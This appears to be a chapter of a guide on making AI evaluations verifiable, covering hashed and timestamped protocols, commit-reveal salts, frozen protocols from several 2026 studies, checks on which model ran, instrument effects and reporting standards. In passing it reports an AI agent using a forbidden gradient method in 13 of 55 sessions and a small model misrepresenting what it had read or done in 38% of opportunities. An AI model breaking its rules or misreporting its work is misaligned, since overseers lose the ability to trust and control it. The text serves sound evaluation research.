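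SHA-256 could also fail one day. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. One of those standards, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, can use SHA-256. This is some evidence that SHA-256 is still sound, but it is not conclusive, because SLH-DSA depends less on collision resistance than a frozen protocol does. With little extra work, a cautious evaluator can publish a second hash from an unrelated function, such as SHA-3, so that a cheat would need two files that match under both functions.

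### From the files to a public date

For the invented test of models A, B and C, the evaluator would do the following:

1. Finish every file: the 600 items and their answers, the prompts, the settings and exact model names, the parser, the judge's instructions, the analysis code, and the rules for deciding each hypothesis.
2. Add a long random string to each file that will stay private.
3. Hash each file, which takes one command on most computers.
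4. List the file names and hashes in a text file, called a *manifest*.
5. Hash the manifest. This one line of 64 characters now covers every file.
6. Send the line to a third party that will record when it arrived.
7. Run the evaluation with software that first recomputes the hashes and stops if any file has changed.
8. Publish the manifest, the files and the random strings, so that anyone can recompute the hashes and compare them with the timestamped one.

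The evaluator can still change anything that isn't in the manifest. If the manifest leaves out the parser, the evaluator can rewrite the parser after seeing the results and every hash will still match. The manifest should also cover the versions of the software that runs the model, since that software can change the scores.

An honest evaluator can still fail the final check, because even an extra space or a different line ending changes the hash. Opening the items in a spreadsheet program and saving them again may introduce such a change, so it is worth keeping an untouched copy.

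To timestamp the manifest's hash, the evaluator can upload it to a registry such as OSF or submit it to OpenTimestamps, a free service that combines many people's hashes into one and records it in Bitcoin's public ledger. With OpenTimestamps, the evaluator keeps a small proof file that links their hash to the ledger entry. Thousands of computers hold copies of the ledger, so backdating an entry is practically impossible, although its time may be off by an hour or two. Either kind of timestamp is evidence that the files existed by a certain date, but not of what the evaluator did before then.

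### Why short predictions need a random string

Suppose the evaluator publishes a hash of the prediction "B, then C, then A". There are only six possible orders, so a developer can hash all six and see which one matches. Predicting the three refusal rates is hardly safer. With 200 items per model, there are about 8 million combinations, and a developer who guesses the format can hash them all on a laptop in seconds.

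Hashing test items one by one has the same weakness. A developer could hash every question in a large public collection and find out which ones the evaluator borrowed.

Adding a long random string, called a *salt*, before hashing prevents this, because outsiders would have to guess the salt too. The evaluator keeps the salt secret until publishing it with the file. Cryptographers call publishing the hash the *commit* step and publishing the file and salt the *reveal* step. The salt doesn't make it easier for the evaluator to cheat, since finding a different prediction and salt with the same hash would still require a collision.

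Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, apply this method to LLM judges. Their judge scores an answer without knowing which model wrote it, then puts a hash of the score and a random salt on a public blockchain. The answering model then reveals its identity, the judge submits the score and salt, and a program on the blockchain checks that they match the hash. Without the salt, anyone could recover the score early by hashing every possible score and comparing the results with the published hash.

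The demonstration used Anvil, a program that simulates a blockchain on the user's own computer, so the ledger gave no independent evidence of when anything happened. On a public ledger the dates would be trustworthy, but a reader still couldn't be sure the judge was blind, because whoever runs the judge could give it the model's name before it scored the answer.

The bias that the protocol is meant to prevent may also be smaller than they suggest. For factual questions, they compared scores with and without the model's name for 18 pairings of judge and model. One of the 18 differences was significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. The shifts were larger on some political questions, but there too they tested many pairings on few questions.

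### Committing to items that nobody can see

Hashes are most useful in AI evaluation for fixing private items in advance. Developers can't train on items they haven't seen, and the evaluator can't quietly replace items that gave unwelcome results. The evaluator of A, B and C could divide the material as follows.

| Part of the invented test | Public before the run | Public later |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses, decision rules, parser, analysis code | In full | Already public |
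| Judge's rubric | In full | Already public |
| Judge's exact prompt | Hash only | In full, when the round ends |
| 600 scored items | One hash per item | 150 items a year, with their salts |

Giving each item its own hash and salt lets the evaluator reveal 150 of the 600 items in the yearly release and keep the other 450 secret. If one hash covered all 600, outsiders would need the whole file to check it. The plan should also base the choice of items on a future random number, such as the result of a lottery draw on a given date. Otherwise the evaluator could release the best-written items and keep the embarrassing ones private.

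Until the items are released, outsiders can't judge whether they are any good. Hashing also doesn't stop the items from reaching the developer of a closed model during the test.

In February 2026, the research mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research whose proofs had never appeared online or in talks. They posted their proofs in encrypted form and invited anyone to try AI systems on the questions, with unrestricted web access. Scientific American reported that the files would decrypt just before midnight on 13 February, so for about a week AI systems could read the questions but could not look up the proofs.

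Anyone with the key to an encrypted file can read the answers in it, whereas a hash is useless until its author publishes the original file. Encryption alone is a slightly weaker commitment, because some methods let a person prepare a file that opens as two different documents under two different keys. An organiser worried about this can also publish a salted hash of the answers.

First Proof also shows how much encrypted files can leave out. The mathematicians had privately tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI before choosing the final ten. They disclosed this and explained that they wanted to find the boundary between questions the models could and couldn't solve, but an outsider couldn't have learned about these tests from the encrypted files.

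Sealing the answers didn't control what the entrants did, either. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and asked it to expand some proofs after expert feedback. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts by human judgment. OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. Because people were involved in these ways, that result doesn't measure what the model does alone, and OpenAI described the process as less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

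Entrants in a challenge can use hashes too. The Ramanujan Machine, a project that uses computers to find mathematical conjectures, ran a challenge in July 2026 and listed the SHA-256 hash and arrival time of each submission on its website. This lets an entrant prove that a solution existed by a certain time without showing it to rivals.

### Three frozen protocols from 2026

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked three models to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds from everyday observations. In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration. For each world, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts into one file and wrote the file's hash into its header. Whenever anyone changes the project, an automatic check recomputes the hash and rejects the change if it doesn't match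 the one in the header. If a criterion turns out to be flawed, Zhang leaves the old file in place and issues a new version with its own hash.

This method catches accidental edits and leaves deliberate ones visible in the project's history, provided nobody rewrites the history. Zhang's claim that it makes drift in the criteria "impossible rather than merely discouraged" goes too far, because someone who edits the file and updates the header will pass the check.

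The frozen file also included a rule for human review. If the two LLM judges disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs for a world, a person would decide every disputed case. It was sensible to fix this rule in advance, because none of the 15 trials passed in the hardest world, and an evaluator who could call for human review at any time might have done so only when the result was disappointing.

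In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer questions when they can and admit ignorance when they can't, which is close to one of the behaviours in the invented test. Before scoring, they hashed the items, prompts, model settings, grader, analysis code and the program that ran the models. They accepted a file of answers only if it carried the hash of the frozen test set and covered exactly the right questions. When a technical fault interrupted a run, they discarded the partial file and started again from the first item. This prevents the easy mistake of publishing a score that comes partly from an earlier version of the test.

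The test items had a flaw that no hash could detect. Meng and colleagues trained a very simple classifier, which looks only at words and short strings of letters, to tell the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones. Given one question of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were typical of the unanswerable questions. A model could therefore get a high score for admitting ignorance by reacting to a question's style, even if it had no way to tell which questions it could answer. Meng and colleagues report this prominently and treat it as a warning about the test's validity. Their frozen files are still useful because anyone can use them to reproduce both the scores and the flaw.

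*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) has the most thorough of the three protocols. The paper studies whether an AI agent can write new abilities, such as multiplying 20-digit numbers, directly into a small model's weights. Before the first session, Rivadeneira Quintero hashed the test sets, the hypotheses, the decision rules and the sentence that would report each possible outcome.

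A registered analysis leaves evaluators free to choose how they word the result, which is how Zhao and colleagues could still call their non-significant gains "encouraging". Sealing the sentences limits that freedom. For the comparison of refusals between C and A, the invented evaluator could have sealed "C refused more harmful requests than A" and "The test did not establish a difference between C and A". With a p-value of about 0.11, the evaluator would have reported the second. Sealing takes little effort, and more evaluators should do it, at least for the sentences that will appear in the abstract.

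Rivadeneira Quintero also used OpenTimestamps to date four manifests. The last covered the raw results from every machine, and Rivadeneira Quintero waited for its Bitcoin entry before gathering the results. An outsider can confirm that order of events for the files, but only Rivadeneira Quintero can know whether anyone looked at the results earlier.

The record of this study is also untidy, with about 30 dated amendments. Rivadeneira Quintero sealed two of them after the computation they governed had run, but before anyone had read the output. One of the two allowed a computation that had run out of memory to move to a larger machine, and the seal came 24 minutes after the move. A more important amendment reclassified ten official sessions as development work, so they no longer counted. An audit found that the agent had used a gradient method in 13 of 55 sessions, against the letter of its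 rules, but Rivadeneira Quintero still counted them.

The paper discloses all of this, so readers can weigh it. I would worry much more about the ten sessions than the 24 minutes, because dropping a round and running another is one of the main things a frozen protocol should prevent. A careful reader would look up how those ten sessions did, and the paper lists them in an appendix.

### Dates, private trials and files that stay closed

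Many researchers freeze their files in Git, a program that records every version of a project. Each saved version, called a commit, has a hash that covers the files, the date and the previous commit, so altering an old commit changes the hash of every commit after it. But Git takes the date from the user's computer, and the user can set it to anything. Someone could write a plan in November, date it October, and build a consistent history on top of it. A commit's hash is good evidence of a date only if someone else has a dated copy of the hash.

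A genuine timestamp doesn't rule out earlier private trials. An evaluator could try 15 prompts, hash a protocol containing the best one in July, and publish the August run as a confirmation, and every hash would match. The best protection is to test a model released after the plan was written, as Thomas and colleagues propose. A public timestamp adds independent evidence that the plan came before the model.

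A hash is also of little use to readers if its author never publishes the file. In *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (Schelpe, 2026), a company reports 100% accuracy for its own product and says it holds a hashed raw file behind every headline number, but it shows those files only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can try the system on a public page, but the public can't recompute the published numbers. The hashes could help a customer who has signed the agreement check that the files haven't changed since the company hashed them.

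### Counting the seals

Someone who seals 20 independent plans, each with a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 60 plans, the chance is 95%. Predictions can be even easier to fake, because sealing all six possible orders of A, B and C guarantees that one is correct, and the forecaster can reveal only that one. This is the same problem as publishing the best of 27 variants, except that each seal has a real date and a matching hash, which make the result look more convincing.

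Readers therefore need to know how many seals an evaluator made. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) similarly complain that people announce when AI systems solve open problems in mathematics but not when they fail, so the public has "a numerator without a denominator". So they fixed a list of 68 open problems, gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem, and reported every result. The best system scored 3% and the others 0%.

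OpenTimestamps doesn't show how many plans an evaluator has timestamped, because it combines hashes from many people and publishes no list of who sent them. An evaluator could timestamp a thousand plans there and leave no public trace of 999 of them. A public list such as the Ramanujan Machine's is better for counting. Its first two entries have the same submitter's name, so a reader can see that there was more than one attempt. An evaluator can get both a timestamp and a public count by numbering each plan in a public registry, timestamping it, and promising to reveal every plan by a stated date, including those that failed. Someone determined to cheat could still register plans under several names.

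### Proving which model ran

The model can change even if all the files in a protocol still match their hashes. If the weights are public, the evaluator can hash them too. Rivadeneira Quintero rebuilt 45 modified models from the saved changes on different machines, and each had the same hash as the original. For Llama-3-8B, Meng and colleagues used a public conversion of the weights and recorded its exact version, but they don't claim that it is identical to Meta's own files.

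With a closed model, the evaluator can identify the model only by the name the provider returns. Zhang's software compares this name with the registered one after every call and stops if they differ. That catches an announced change of version, but a provider could alter the model, or send some requests to a different one, and return the same name. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, froze the plan for a study of six model configurations in October 2026. Jhang notes that the frozen names identify what the study requested, and that changes on the provider's side couldn't be verified. One of the six configurations needed a second period of data collection in November. Jhang kept the two batches separate in the records so readers can compare them, although a difference wouldn't prove that the model had changed.

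Two technologies could provide stronger evidence. The first is secure hardware, a chip that hashes the program and weights loaded into it and signs a statement of what it ran. Anyone can check the signature with the chip's manufacturer. If the developer had published a hash of the model's weights at release, the statement would link each answer to those weights without revealing them. The evaluator could also keep the items private by encrypting them so that only the program on the chip can read them.

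The slowdown is small. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), measured it at less than 7% for most typical queries to language models. The bigger problem is that everyone has to trust the chip, which usually sits in a building that the developer controls. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD secure processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then forge the statements those processors sign. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is hard for an ordinary hacker to get but easy for a developer testing its own model.

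The second technology is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that a computation was done correctly while revealing nothing about its secret inputs. Pardasani and Singh note that a provider could use one to show, without disclosing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, and so couldn't substitute a larger model during a test. This doesn't require trust in a chip, but it takes far more computing. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proofs for the 600 items in the invented test would take about 150 hours for each model, and longer for the leading models, which are much larger.

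Even a perfect proof would cover only the computation. The developer might still have trained that model on the test, or might serve customers a different one. Both methods also need the developer's cooperation, since an outsider can't produce a proof about weights that someone else holds.

A simpler solution is for someone independent to run the test. In First Proof's first round, entrants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much human help the systems had. For the next round, the organisers accepted only programs that call publicly available models, and ran all four entries themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each program started on a fresh cloud machine, received the ten problems in one file, and had 24 hours to finish with no further input. The organisers published the code, logs and solutions, and describe the systems' autonomy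 as "near-guaranteed", which is fair. They kept the same arrangement for the five systems in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

The models still ran on their providers' computers, so this method has the same gap as Zhang's check of the model's name. Readers also have to trust the organisers, who disclose that they have accepted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the method prevented the retries, expert feedback and hand-picked attempts of the first round without special hardware or proofs. For most evaluations of closed models, an independent operator and a timestamped manifest are probably the best protection available at a reasonable price.

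## Running the evaluation and writing the report

Readers can't tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the test unless the report describes the test setup. In earlier examples, parsers and token limits changed scores by tens of points. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) found effects of that size from changing the answers a test allows a model to give, though evaluators rarely think of these as a choice they are making.

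### One more permitted verdict

Bronder built a text adventure in which the language model GLM-5.2 explores a network of sites in search of a target. Most actions use up part of a limited budget. Another model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, narrates the game and translates the player's free text into commands. The player can stop at any time and give a verdict on its quest, and ordinary software checks that verdict against the true state of the game. A player that completes the quest wins immediately, so one that stops and declares it complete is always wrong.

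In the first series of games, the player could give only two verdicts, "complete" and "unreachable", which Bronder calls strong claims. In the second series, it could also say "incomplete". Bronder ran the same four situations ten times each under both sets of rules.

| Outcome (40 games in each column) | Two verdicts allowed | Three verdicts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 | 7 |
| Unreachable | 16 | 0 |
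| Incomplete | Not available | 28 |
| Budget ran out first | 2 | 5 |

Strong claims fell from 38 of 40 in the first series to 7 of 40 in the second, although the same model, GLM-5.2, played in both. An evaluator who ran only the first series would probably have called it overconfident, and one who ran only the second might have called it cautious.

The new verdict may not explain the whole change, because Bronder also rewrote the translating model's instructions. In the first series, that model had to record any verdict other than "complete" as "unreachable". In the second, it had to choose the weaker claim whenever the player's message was ambiguous, which would produce more "incomplete" verdicts even if the player's messages were the same. Bronder also warns that the provider could have changed the model between the two series, though they ran within about a day of each other.

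The result also doesn't show that the player became more honest. "Incomplete" can never be wrong in this game, so a model could choose it just to be safe. Bronder studied one player model with one narrator in one invented world, and doesn't expect effects of the same size elsewhere. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust any claim about a model's character that rests on a single version of a test.

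### Four checks on the instrument

Bronder proposes four checks to make before treating a model's verdicts as evidence about the model:

1. Allow a weaker answer, and count how many responses move to it.
2. Run a version that tells the model what counts as success.
3. Calculate error rates among the cases that reached a verdict, and check whether a limited budget stopped others from reaching one.
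4. Repeat each situation at least ten times and report the spread of outcomes.

The first check exposes a gap in the invented test of models A, B and C. When the user insists that Saturn is the largest planet, a model might reply that it is no longer sure. A parser that can record only "kept" or "dropped" would misclassify that reply. Before registering the plan, the evaluator could add a third category and state whether it counts as a failure.

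The second and third checks belong together. In another experiment, Bronder added one sentence telling the player that only a particular action, not a declaration, completes the quest. False verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58, but the player also gave verdicts in only 10 games, down from 43. Among games with a verdict, false verdicts fell from 18 of 43 to 0 of 10, and a result of 0 in 10 is compatible with a true rate of almost 30%. The added sentence probably reduced false verdicts, but much of the drop came from players not giving a verdict at all.

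The fourth check matters most when a test has few situations. Under the two-verdict rules, ten runs of one situation produced two "complete" verdicts, seven "unreachable" verdicts and one exhausted budget, so a single run could have supported any of three conclusions. The invented test has 200 items per behaviour, and running each once gives a sound estimate of the average rate. Running 20 items ten times each would usually give a less precise one. But one run per item can't show how consistently a model handles that item.

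### What to record during the run

The software checks the frozen files before the first item and the model's name after every reply. NAAIMES, the international measurement network, also recommends starting with small runs to catch bugs, and comparing early results with published scores in case the provider is serving a degraded copy of the model. The comparison can catch real faults, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to keep changing settings until the results resemble the published scores. Evaluators can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how large a discrepancy to investigate, and by using only items that won't count toward the final score.

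NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep every input and output, including the judge's, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. They should also label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without these labels, an evaluator could easily mistake a lucky debugging run for the final one, or be tempted to present it that way.

The original text matters because some errors cannot be found from the recorded verdicts alone. In one of Bronder's games, the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the translating model recorded this as a decision to stop, with the verdict "complete" and a confidence of 75%. In a later series, 256 games ended in a verdict. Bronder found that the translating model had supplied the decision to stop in eight of them, and three more were unclear. Ten of these eleven games had the verdict "complete". Leaving out all eleven changed which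 of three narrating styles produced the fewest strong claims, although the styles were too close to distinguish in either case.

The log should also record why an answer is missing or unusable. If the connection fails before the model replies, the evaluator can safely resend the item. If the model runs out of tokens, resending the item gives it a second attempt, so the evaluator has to apply the same rule to every model. If the provider's filter blocks a harmful request, the product has refused it, but the model may never have received it.

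A judge might refuse to grade an answer because it contains dangerous instructions. If the evaluator drops those items, the worst answers disappear from the results and the model looks safer than it is. A person should grade these answers instead, under a rule in the registered plan.

### Whether the behaviour had a chance to appear

A behaviour may be missing from the results because the test never gave the model occasion to show it. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 conversations to test whether a model falsely claims to have used a tool, and finds no such claims. If all 200 conversations called for the tool, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. If only 12 did, it could be as high as 22%. If none did, the run provides no evidence about the behaviour.

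These limits come from the formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of independent opportunities. When n is more than about 30, 3/n is a good approximation. A report that gives only the number of conversations would look equally reassuring in all three cases.

vimalnaran, in *OpenBehaviour*, describes free software that counts these opportunities. It plays out conversations of several turns and records each point at which the behaviour could have appeared. If the test never applied some type of pressure, the software leaves the result for that type open and doesn't credit the model with resisting it. It also lists truncated replies and repairs to the test separately from findings about the model.

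In a set of 150 cases on deception, Gemma, a small Google model, had 310 direct opportunities to misrepresent things such as what it had read or done, and it did so in 117 of them (38%). The result comes from one run of one model, and the same OpenAI model both guided and judged the conversations, so the rate is less informative than the method of counting.

In the invented test, a model has a chance to admit ignorance only when it doesn't know the answer, so the evaluator asks about things that don't exist, such as a made-up drug. If the questions were about real but obscure facts, a knowledgeable model would have fewer chances to admit ignorance, and the evaluator might mistake this for bluffing.

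### A specimen report for Model A

The invented evaluator's report for Model A begins with its behavioural profile.

| Behaviour (invented data) | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a correct answer when the user objects | 184 of 200 | 92% | 87 to 95% |
| Admits ignorance | 110 of 200 | 55% | 48 to 62% |
| Refuses harmful requests | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74 to 85% |

The rest of the report could fit on a page or two.

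| Part of the report | Entry for Model A (invented) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help companies choose a general-purpose assistant, not to certify that a model is safe |
| Conditions | Exact version name, reached through the provider's programming interface; English only; no standing instructions or tools; 2,000-token limit; default randomness; one run per item |
| Chances to appear | 200 for each behaviour. The script supplied a correct first answer before each objection, and the ignorance questions were about things that don't exist. |
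| Registration and hash | The evaluator registered the plan on OSF on 2 March and timestamped the manifest's hash the same day. The run took place on 4 and 5 March. (A real report would give the link and all 64 characters.) |
| Registered comparisons | A kept correct answers more often than B, by 14 points. B admitted ignorance more often than A, by 26 points. The test did not establish a difference between C and A in refusing harmful requests (6 points, p = 0.11). |
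| Failures | Seven calls failed before A replied, and the script sent them again. No reply reached the token limit, the provider's filter blocked no requests, and the judge graded every answer it received. |
| Deviations | The registered parser could not read 24 of C's answers. The evaluator repaired it after seeing the first scores and ran the new version on all three models. A's count is 184 with either version. |
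| Trial runs | The evaluator tried three wordings of the user's objection on Model B, using 40 other items. B kept its answer 90%, 80% and 65% of the time. The evaluator chose the second wording as the most natural. |
| Exploratory | A admitted ignorance on 22 of 60 medical questions (37%) and 88 of 140 others (63%). The evaluator noticed this afterwards, while comparing eight subjects. |
| Claims the data do not support | That A changes its mind when it should; that it answers harmless requests; that it would score the same with other prompts, languages or tools; that its developer did not train on similar items |

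The intervals use Wilson's method, which includes every true rate reasonably compatible with the observed count. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, as in the first section, would give 88% to 96% for the first row. The two methods differ more when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model passed all 200 items, the simpler method would give an interval of 100% to 100%, whereas Wilson's would give 98% to 100%. When items come in related groups, neither method is adequate on its own. In its 2026 work on statistics for benchmarks, NIST demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences between items as well as between models.

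The purpose comes first because it determines whether the remaining entries are adequate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly recommends first stating the evaluation's intent and the contexts of use it is meant to inform. Two hundred items may be plenty for a company that wants to rule out the weakest of three assistants. A hospital that wants to use A for medical questions would learn more from the exploratory entry than from the overall 55%, but should have someone repeat that comparison on new items before relying on it.

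The trial runs change how a reader should understand the 92%. A's interval accounts for the choice of items but not for the wording of the objection, and changing the wording moved B's rate by 25 points, more than three times the width of that interval. Nobody tried the other two wordings on A, so its rate might vary as much or hardly at all.

The last row lists some inferences a reader might naturally draw from the table. A model that never changed its answers would score 100% on the first behaviour, even if it ignored good evidence. The software vimalnaran describes guards against this by including conversations in which the user supplies real new evidence. Gemma scored 97 out of 100 on distinguishing such evidence from mere pressure. The evaluator in the invented example would need similar items before calling A's behaviour good judgement rather than stubbornness.

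### How a headline could mislead

A's developer could use the first row of the profile to announce that "Model A gets it right 92% of the time". The number is correct, but the script had already supplied the right answer in each of those conversations, and A only had to keep it. The test didn't measure how often A finds the right answer on its own.

A critic could use the same table to write "Model A bluffs on almost half of hard questions" or "Model A helps with one harmful request in five". The first headline is misleading because the questions were about things that don't exist, and those aren't typical hard questions. The second counts every answer that wasn't a refusal as help, although some may have been useless. Readers may also think A helps with a fifth of the harmful requests it receives from the public, but the 20% depends on which requests the evaluator wrote.

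A more accurate summary would be "Model A usually kept correct answers under pressure but often failed to admit ignorance". It still leaves out refusals and is unlikely to be used as a headline. Other people will shorten the results anyway, so the evaluator should put a short version next to the table, ideally one sealed before the run.

### What reporting standards require

Several recent documents describe what an evaluation report should contain. STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a 2025 checklist for developers, written in consultation with 23 experts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide called AI 800-2 in January 2026. Reuel and colleagues presented Evaluation Cards that June as a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a community of evaluation researchers. The NAAIMES network's guide followed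 in July. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes the guide as the network's first best-practice document.

| Standard | Main use | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Public results from any benchmark | The benchmark's design, the settings of the run, who reported the score, and how it compares with other reports | Trial runs, commitments before the run and changes during it, which belong in linked registrations |
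| NAAIMES guide | Outside evaluators using existing automated tests | Purpose, construct, a record of every setting tried, full logs, and uncertainty | How to interpret results; tests of tendencies, refusals and agents; how to build a new test |
| STREAM, version 1 | Developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | What the test covers, how the developer ran it, and how the result affected decisions | Every other subject |
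| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Practices for setting objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting results | Most of what is specific to behavioural tests, because it concentrates on capabilities |

None of these fits the specimen well. The NAAIMES guide excludes tests of tendencies, and therefore all of A's profile, but its advice on logs and settings applies just as well to them. It calls preregistration best practice, but only in its glossary. Someone evaluating behaviour could follow the guide during the run, use the Evaluation Cards fields to describe the settings, and link to the registration for everything that happened before and during the test.

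All four are voluntary. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a firmer rule, requiring model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. The code binds only the companies that sign it.

NIST's comment period for AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and the NAAIMES guide still linked to the draft in July. One response, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asked NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate field and to consider readers without technical training. The second request is sensible because insurers and regulators may rely on a score without being able to judge a parser. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on another kind of test, which measures how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

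### How much developers report now

Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models to measure how completely evaluations are reported. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The median benchmark had information for only 10.7% of the fields they checked. When a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none.

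The figures cover only what the project's software could find in its sources, so some of the missing settings may be in documents it didn't read. But a setting that is hard to find is of little use to a buyer comparing models. A more serious problem is that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported a score, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Differences in settings may explain many of these gaps, but readers can't check that when the reports leave the settings out.

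For STREAM, Reed and colleagues (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on example test items and on the methods used to draw out the model's abilities.

Both studies are better read as baselines than as evidence of whether developers comply with a standard, because the developers published those three reports before STREAM existed and most of the results in the other study predate Evaluation Cards. If reporting on new models is just as sparse in 2027, that will be some evidence that voluntary standards aren't enough.

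The EvalEval Coalition's website treats "every absent field as a claim not made". This is fair when an evaluator never tested a model in other languages and doesn't claim to have. It is too generous when the missing field is the parser or the token limit, because the evaluator has still published a score that depends on it.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

People may discover faults in a benchmark months after a run is reported. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to carry an audit trail, with the contents listed earlier, and to show how much uncertainty remains. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro fell short of this because the company published its conclusions but not its label for each task, so others couldn't use the audits to recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone.

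Suppose outsiders find that 10 of the 200 ignorance items are faulty, and A passed two of them. The audit trail would list the 10 items, explain why each is faulty, and give A's score both with them (110 of 200, or 55%) and without them (108 of 190, or 57%). The people who decide which items are faulty shouldn't know which models failed them. Otherwise, the audit could become another way to adjust the test until it gives the preferred result.

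Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not say what the test contained or who had checked it. A company may have good reasons to keep the items private, but it could still publish how many there are, how they were reviewed and what share the reviewers found faulty.

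Most teams that run small leaderboards couldn't afford an audit as thorough as OpenAI's first one, but they could review a random sample of 50 items and publish the result with its margin of error. That would be much more useful than saying that experts had checked the benchmark.

### When a long form hides a weak test

Detailed forms can also make a weak test look rigorous. A test can measure the wrong thing even when every setting is documented, and a completeness score of 100% would show only that every field was filled in. *Know2Guess*, for example, used carefully frozen files, but the style of its unanswerable questions revealed that they were unanswerable.

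Bronder's study is another example. It has logged amendments, hashed records and repeated audits, but its most striking comparison still changes the allowed verdicts and the translator's instructions at the same time. A reader impressed by the procedures could easily miss this, but readers can find the problem only because Bronder describes both changes and warns against crediting the new verdict alone.

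Forms also take time, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators have rarely adopted earlier ones. They therefore fill in most fields automatically from existing records, partly with a language model. This saves work, but the evaluator no longer has to think about whether the test measures what it should, as they would when filling in the form by hand.

The evaluator's time is better spent writing a short first page. For Model A, that page would contain the three counts with their intervals, the conditions, any deviation that changed a figure, and the claims the data do not support. The rest, including the full prompts and logs, can go in an attachment for people who want to rerun the test.
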